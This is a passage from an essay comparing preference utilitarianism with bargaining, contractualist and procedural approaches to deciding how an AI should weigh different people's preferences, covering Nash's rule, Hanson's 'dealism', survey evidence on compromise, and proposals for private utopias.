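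Nash's rule can also include explicit weights, as exponents. If Victor's preferences should count double, we square his gain before multiplying. With X as the disagreement point, this lowers the chance of Z from 75% to 33%. So the rule doesn't need a common unit of strength, but a designer still has to decide how much each person matters.

It can ignore the unit only because it treats a 1% rise in Uma's gain as equal to a 1% rise in Victor's. A defender of summing can object that this is also a comparison between people, and sometimes a bad one. If we knew that Victor wanted Y a thousand times as much as Uma wanted Z, the AI couldn't use that knowledge, because multiplying his numbers by 1,000 wouldn't change its choice.

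### Hanson's deals

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that people with more to offer will do better. In a LessWrong discussion, he called his version of utilitarianism "dealism" and described an AI's goal as an implicit deal whose scope the designer chooses. The designer could enforce his own preferences on everyone, or have the AI weigh the preferences of every creature that has ever existed or could exist. Hanson worried that anything between these extremes might be a slippery slope. A designer might first leave out possible creatures, then future ones, then animals, and end up serving a few friends on the project.

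A wide scope can still come with unequal weights. On Hanson's view, a creature gets weight because it has something to offer, or because others who have something to offer care about it. A stray dog that nobody cares about therefore gets no weight. If Uma cares about her own dog a tenth as much as she cares about herself, that dog might get a tenth of her weight.

Another participant asked why animals should get any weight when they have so little to offer. Hanson replied that deals can be lopsided, and that those with little to offer may get little in return. Someone else argued for ignoring chickens' preferences altogether, because chickens offer little except their meat and can't threaten anybody. Critics complained that this was closer to "might is right" than to utilitarianism. One participant argued that once a Friendly AI is running the world, no creature has anything to offer it,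 so all creatures should count equally. Someone replied that people would make the deal earlier, while building the AI, and that those who helped would get more. This would give the largest weights to the programmers and their backers, but Yudkowsky thought they had no claim to a larger vote than anyone else.

Hanson thought that the best deals look much like maximising a weighted average of people's utilities, so the term "weights" still applies here. A preference utilitarian can agree that an AI project may have to promise a powerful government extra influence in return for its cooperation. But needing the government's cooperation doesn't show that its officials' preferences matter more than a farmer's.

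### Which compromise do people prefer?

If bargaining gives a better account than summing of what people consider fair, that would be some reason to use it. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested this by asking people to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal would help three equally large groups by different amounts, for example by making medical visits cheaper. In one scenario, the choice came down to these two:

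| | First group saves | Second group saves | Third group saves | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal savings | $1 | $101 | $101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Equal savings | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | **132,651** |

Participants had to pick the "best compromise". In other versions the benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys or extra years of life. The main test used 18 scenarios in which the sum and the product favoured different proposals. The participants were US adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, 102 in each of four conditions. Some saw only the numbers, while others also saw a chart showing the sum as an area, a chart showing the product as a volume, or both.

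In every condition, most answers matched the product. Among people who saw at least one chart, 67% to 76% of answers matched it, and 11% to 18% matched the sum. Without charts, the figures were 54% and 17%. Even people who saw only the area chart, which made the sum easy to see, mostly chose the proposal that matched the product.

The results without charts are less reliable. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of the answers given without charts were for it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Moore and colleagues concluded that people need the charts to make sense of the numbers.

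This is good evidence that people dislike proposals that leave one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence against preference utilitarianism, because the researchers added up dollars, days and years, whereas a preference utilitarian adds up how much people want them. If the first $50 means more to someone than the next $50, the sum of utilities may favour equal savings too. Moore and colleagues note that maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms. In the scenario above, the logarithms add up to about 11.8 for equal savings and 9.2 for unequal ones. So the participants could have been adding up utilities, if they assumed that each extra dollar or year matters less than the one before.

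A mild dislike of inequality would also explain the answers. The researchers compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Participants favoured the product wherever the two methods gave different answers, but with two of the milder penalties the answers were always the same. The experiment also did not test the hardest part of bargaining, because it stipulated what each group would get without an agreement instead of leaving the groups to argue about it.

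The choice of rule may not often matter in simple cases. When Moore and colleagues listed all the scenarios they could build from benefits of 1, 51 or 101, the two rules disagreed in 0.8% of them, though they disagreed in 17% when the benefits were random numbers between 1 and 101. In data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save, they disagreed in 89 of 12,600 comparisons.

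### Bargaining once, over the weights

An AI would rarely have the time or information to work out a full bargain, so Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest that it approximate one. They define the ideal agreement as the one that maximizes Nash's product of people's gains, measured from what would happen without cooperation. The AI can ask the people affected to negotiate, simulate their negotiation, or apply a rule from an earlier negotiation. It chooses the method with the highest expected product after a deduction for the resources the method uses.

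One of the methods that take less effort is a weighted sum. People bargain over "welfare trade-off ratios", the weights each will place on the others' welfare, instead of bargaining over every case. The AI then uses those weights to calculate expected utilities. Levine and colleagues suggest that equal weights might be a reasonable default.

They present this as a way to save effort, but it can also give everyone a better result. The AI in the earlier example is equally likely to face a choice between A = (0, 4) and B = (1, 1) or between B and C = (4, 0). If it applies Nash's rule to each choice separately, with (0, 0) as the fallback, it picks A with probability one third in the first case and C with probability one third in the second. Uma and Victor then each have an expected utility of about 1.33. If they instead bargain once over what to do in both cases, they agree on A in the first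 and C in the second, and each has an expected utility of 2. An AI that adds up their utilities makes the same choices.

A defender of summing can welcome this. If an AI has to make many decisions, the people it serves are better off agreeing on weights at the start and letting it add up their weighted preferences. Bargaining then becomes a way to choose the weights, and what each person would get without an agreement still affects who gets the larger weight.

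The formula for choosing a method also brings back the problem of units, because the AI subtracts a cost from a product. Suppose a rule of thumb would choose Z for Uma and Victor, with a product of 3, and a simulated negotiation would find the 75% lottery, with a product of 3.125, at an extra cost of 0.5. The simulation isn't worth it, because it adds only 0.125 to the product. On Victor's large scale, the products are 3,000 and 3,125, so the simulation adds 125 and is well worth it. Nash's rule is unaffected by such rescaling only when the AI compares products with each other and nothing else.

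### Norms for each role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, rejects the idea of one AI that maximises anything for humanity as a whole. It proposes many AI systems instead, each following norms that the people concerned have negotiated for its role. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant should serve its user without harming others.

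Part of the argument is practical. Inferring everyone's preferences and planning the world's production around them would face the same difficulties as central planning. No company or government that could realistically build such an AI has an incentive to make it impartial, and an impartial one would still concentrate enormous power in a single system. Norms require much less. Largely self-interested parties can agree to them because each expects to benefit, and an AI can keep within a limited set of constraints without knowing what everybody wants.

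The other part is moral. People will probably never agree on a single scale for ranking all outcomes, but they can agree on rules while still disagreeing about what is valuable. For example, most users of a chatbot might enjoy having it reproduce copyrighted stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that we might still give the copyright holders a veto, because they could reasonably reject a policy that ignores their claim.

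If people can't agree, the AI could follow the norms they would agree on hypothetically. Where one person's AI hardly affects anybody else, each person can have a separate system and lose only the benefits of cooperating. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect serious problems only where AI systems substantially harm other people. Even then, they hope the parties would at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

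Working out the details of these alternatives still requires comparisons between people. A veto gives one group's preference on one subject more weight than any number of opposing ones. To tell whether a burden on others is "substantial", we have to compare it with something. Rosa and Henry might negotiate a rule against flights between midnight and five, but extending the ban to six would let Rosa sleep longer and leave Henry with fewer flights. A hypothetical agreement can't settle when the ban should end unless the designers specify how much each side would concede.

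The paper claims that every such comparison needs a moral justification, which preferences alone can't provide. It does accept some comparisons, for instance that one person's wish to avoid severe illness should count for more than another's wish to avoid the inconvenience of a mask.

A preference utilitarian could adopt much of this programme. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the procedure an AI follows from the standard by which we judge its results. The problems with central planning count against an AI that tries to calculate the sum, but they leave open whether a good set of norms is one that satisfies people's preferences best overall. This reply seems right to me. The standard would also give Rosa and Henry a way to choose the hour, if somebody had put their preferences on a common scale. But the reply doesn't give people who reject the standard a reason to accept the norms.

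### Fair procedures

Someone who rejects the standard might still accept a decision that came from a fair process. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Gabriel (2020) argues that we should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse as fair, rather than for the true moral theory to build into an AI. Even if we found the true theory, we couldn't prove it to everyone else, so building it in would mean imposing it on them. In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), a talk on joint work with Geoffrey Keeling, he adds that an AI's operation must be justified to the people it affects.

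Gabriel discusses three ways to find such principles and the doubts about each. The first is to look for principles that people already share, though perhaps for different reasons. Human rights are the obvious candidate. Rights against violence and interference have wide support but leave most decisions open. Rights to food, housing or health care would guide an AI further, but fewer people agree on them. Codes of AI ethics also appear to agree with one another, but a survey of 84 of them found that companies had written the largest share and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

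Another approach, based on the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, is to ask which principles people would choose if they didn't know who they were or what they believed. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and to remain under some human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out.

Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend summing. He reasoned that if you have an equal chance of being anyone, you should choose whatever gives people the highest average utility, which means weighting everyone equally. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would protect whoever was worst off. On either view, people behind the veil would have to compare being Uma in Y with being Victor in Y, and not knowing who they are doesn't help them work out how her scale relates to his.

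The third possibility is a vote on the principles, which would give them a legitimacy that no argument could. But Gabriel asks whether individuals or states should be represented, and the answer is itself a choice of weights. If a country of one million people and a country of one billion each get one vote, a citizen of the smaller country has a thousand times the voting weight of a citizen of the larger. Another vote can't settle this, because people would first have to decide how many votes each participant gets.

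Equal votes also ignore how much is at stake for each person. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract that builds on Gabriel's approach, uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. One way to do this is a lottery. If one patient's claim to a treatment were three times as strong as another's, the first might get a 75% chance and the second 25%. But someone must decide how much stronger one claim is than the other before the draw, and that is the same kind of interpersonal comparison that summing preferences requires.

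People can accept a fair vote that goes against them, but few would accept weights that a company chose in private. A defender of summing can agree, since an elected body could set the weights and the AI could then sum the weighted preferences. The defender would add that a fair procedure can still produce a bad result, as when a majority votes to ignore a minority's suffering, and that we need some standard to explain why that result is bad.

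### Separate shares of the future

If a powerful AI gives humanity far more resources, people may not need to agree on much. One participant in a LessWrong discussion suggested that, at a minimum, such an AI could build each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wanted. Under this proposal, people who liked the same kind of world could join together, and nobody could simulate another existing person without their consent.

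The participant proposed to arrive at this by bargaining, with everyone's death as the disagreement point, assuming that everyone will die if nobody builds a safe AI. Since everyone would die without an agreement, nobody could gain an advantage by having a better fallback or making threats. But the result still depends on how people feel about dying. Suppose Ann and Bob have ten units of resources to divide. Each values every unit at 1, but Ann values bare survival at 8 and Bob values it at 2. Under Nash's rule, Ann gets only two units even though she values survival more, and Bob gets eight, because that brings each of them to a total gain of 10.

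People also have preferences about one another's lives. Suppose a million people hate a notorious criminal, and tormenting him would increase each of their gains by 0.01%. Together, those increases would multiply the product by about 10 to the power of 43, so Nash's rule would let them torment him until his life was barely better than death. The same participant thought that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's rule would protect him better. It gives everyone, as far as possible, the same fraction of the most they could have gained. For Uma and Victor, with X as the fallback, it gives a 57% chance of Z. But under this rule, a few people whose wishes are incompatible with everyone else's could lower the fraction for everyone. The participant suggested that the AI might need to filter out such people, which would mean giving them a weight of zero.

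A later version of the proposal has two rounds of bargaining. Suppose Iris wants Joel to pray every day, and Joel doesn't want to. In the first round, the AI treats Iris's wishes about Joel's experiences as if they were already satisfied, so she has no reason to give anything up for them. The outcome of that round becomes the disagreement point for the second round, where all her wishes count. Joel can then agree to pray if Iris offers him something he wants more, or he can refuse and keep what he got in the first round.

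If an AI gives everyone a separate, equal share of resources instead of summing their preferences, nobody gains by claiming to want things more strongly, and a utility monster can't take anyone else's share. The original proposal loses some of this protection because it sets the shares by bargaining over utilities. People could then lie about which outcomes they consider worse than death, and if enough of them did, no agreement might be possible.

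The size of each person's share now replaces the weight on their preferences. An equal division of galaxies gives someone who wants a cottage and a garden as much as someone whose plans would fill every available galaxy. A preference utilitarian would consider most of the first person's share wasted. The larger decision is who gets a share at all. The proposal includes only people alive when the AI starts, so everyone born later would depend on those people's goodwill.

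Defenders of summing can also point out that summing would usually lead to separate worlds, for the same reason that a chatbot does better by giving different people different answers. Where the two approaches differ, summing is sometimes more humane. The participant conceded that someone could fill a private utopia with newly created people of low status to lord it over them. Those people would have no share of their own, but a preference utilitarian would count their preferences.
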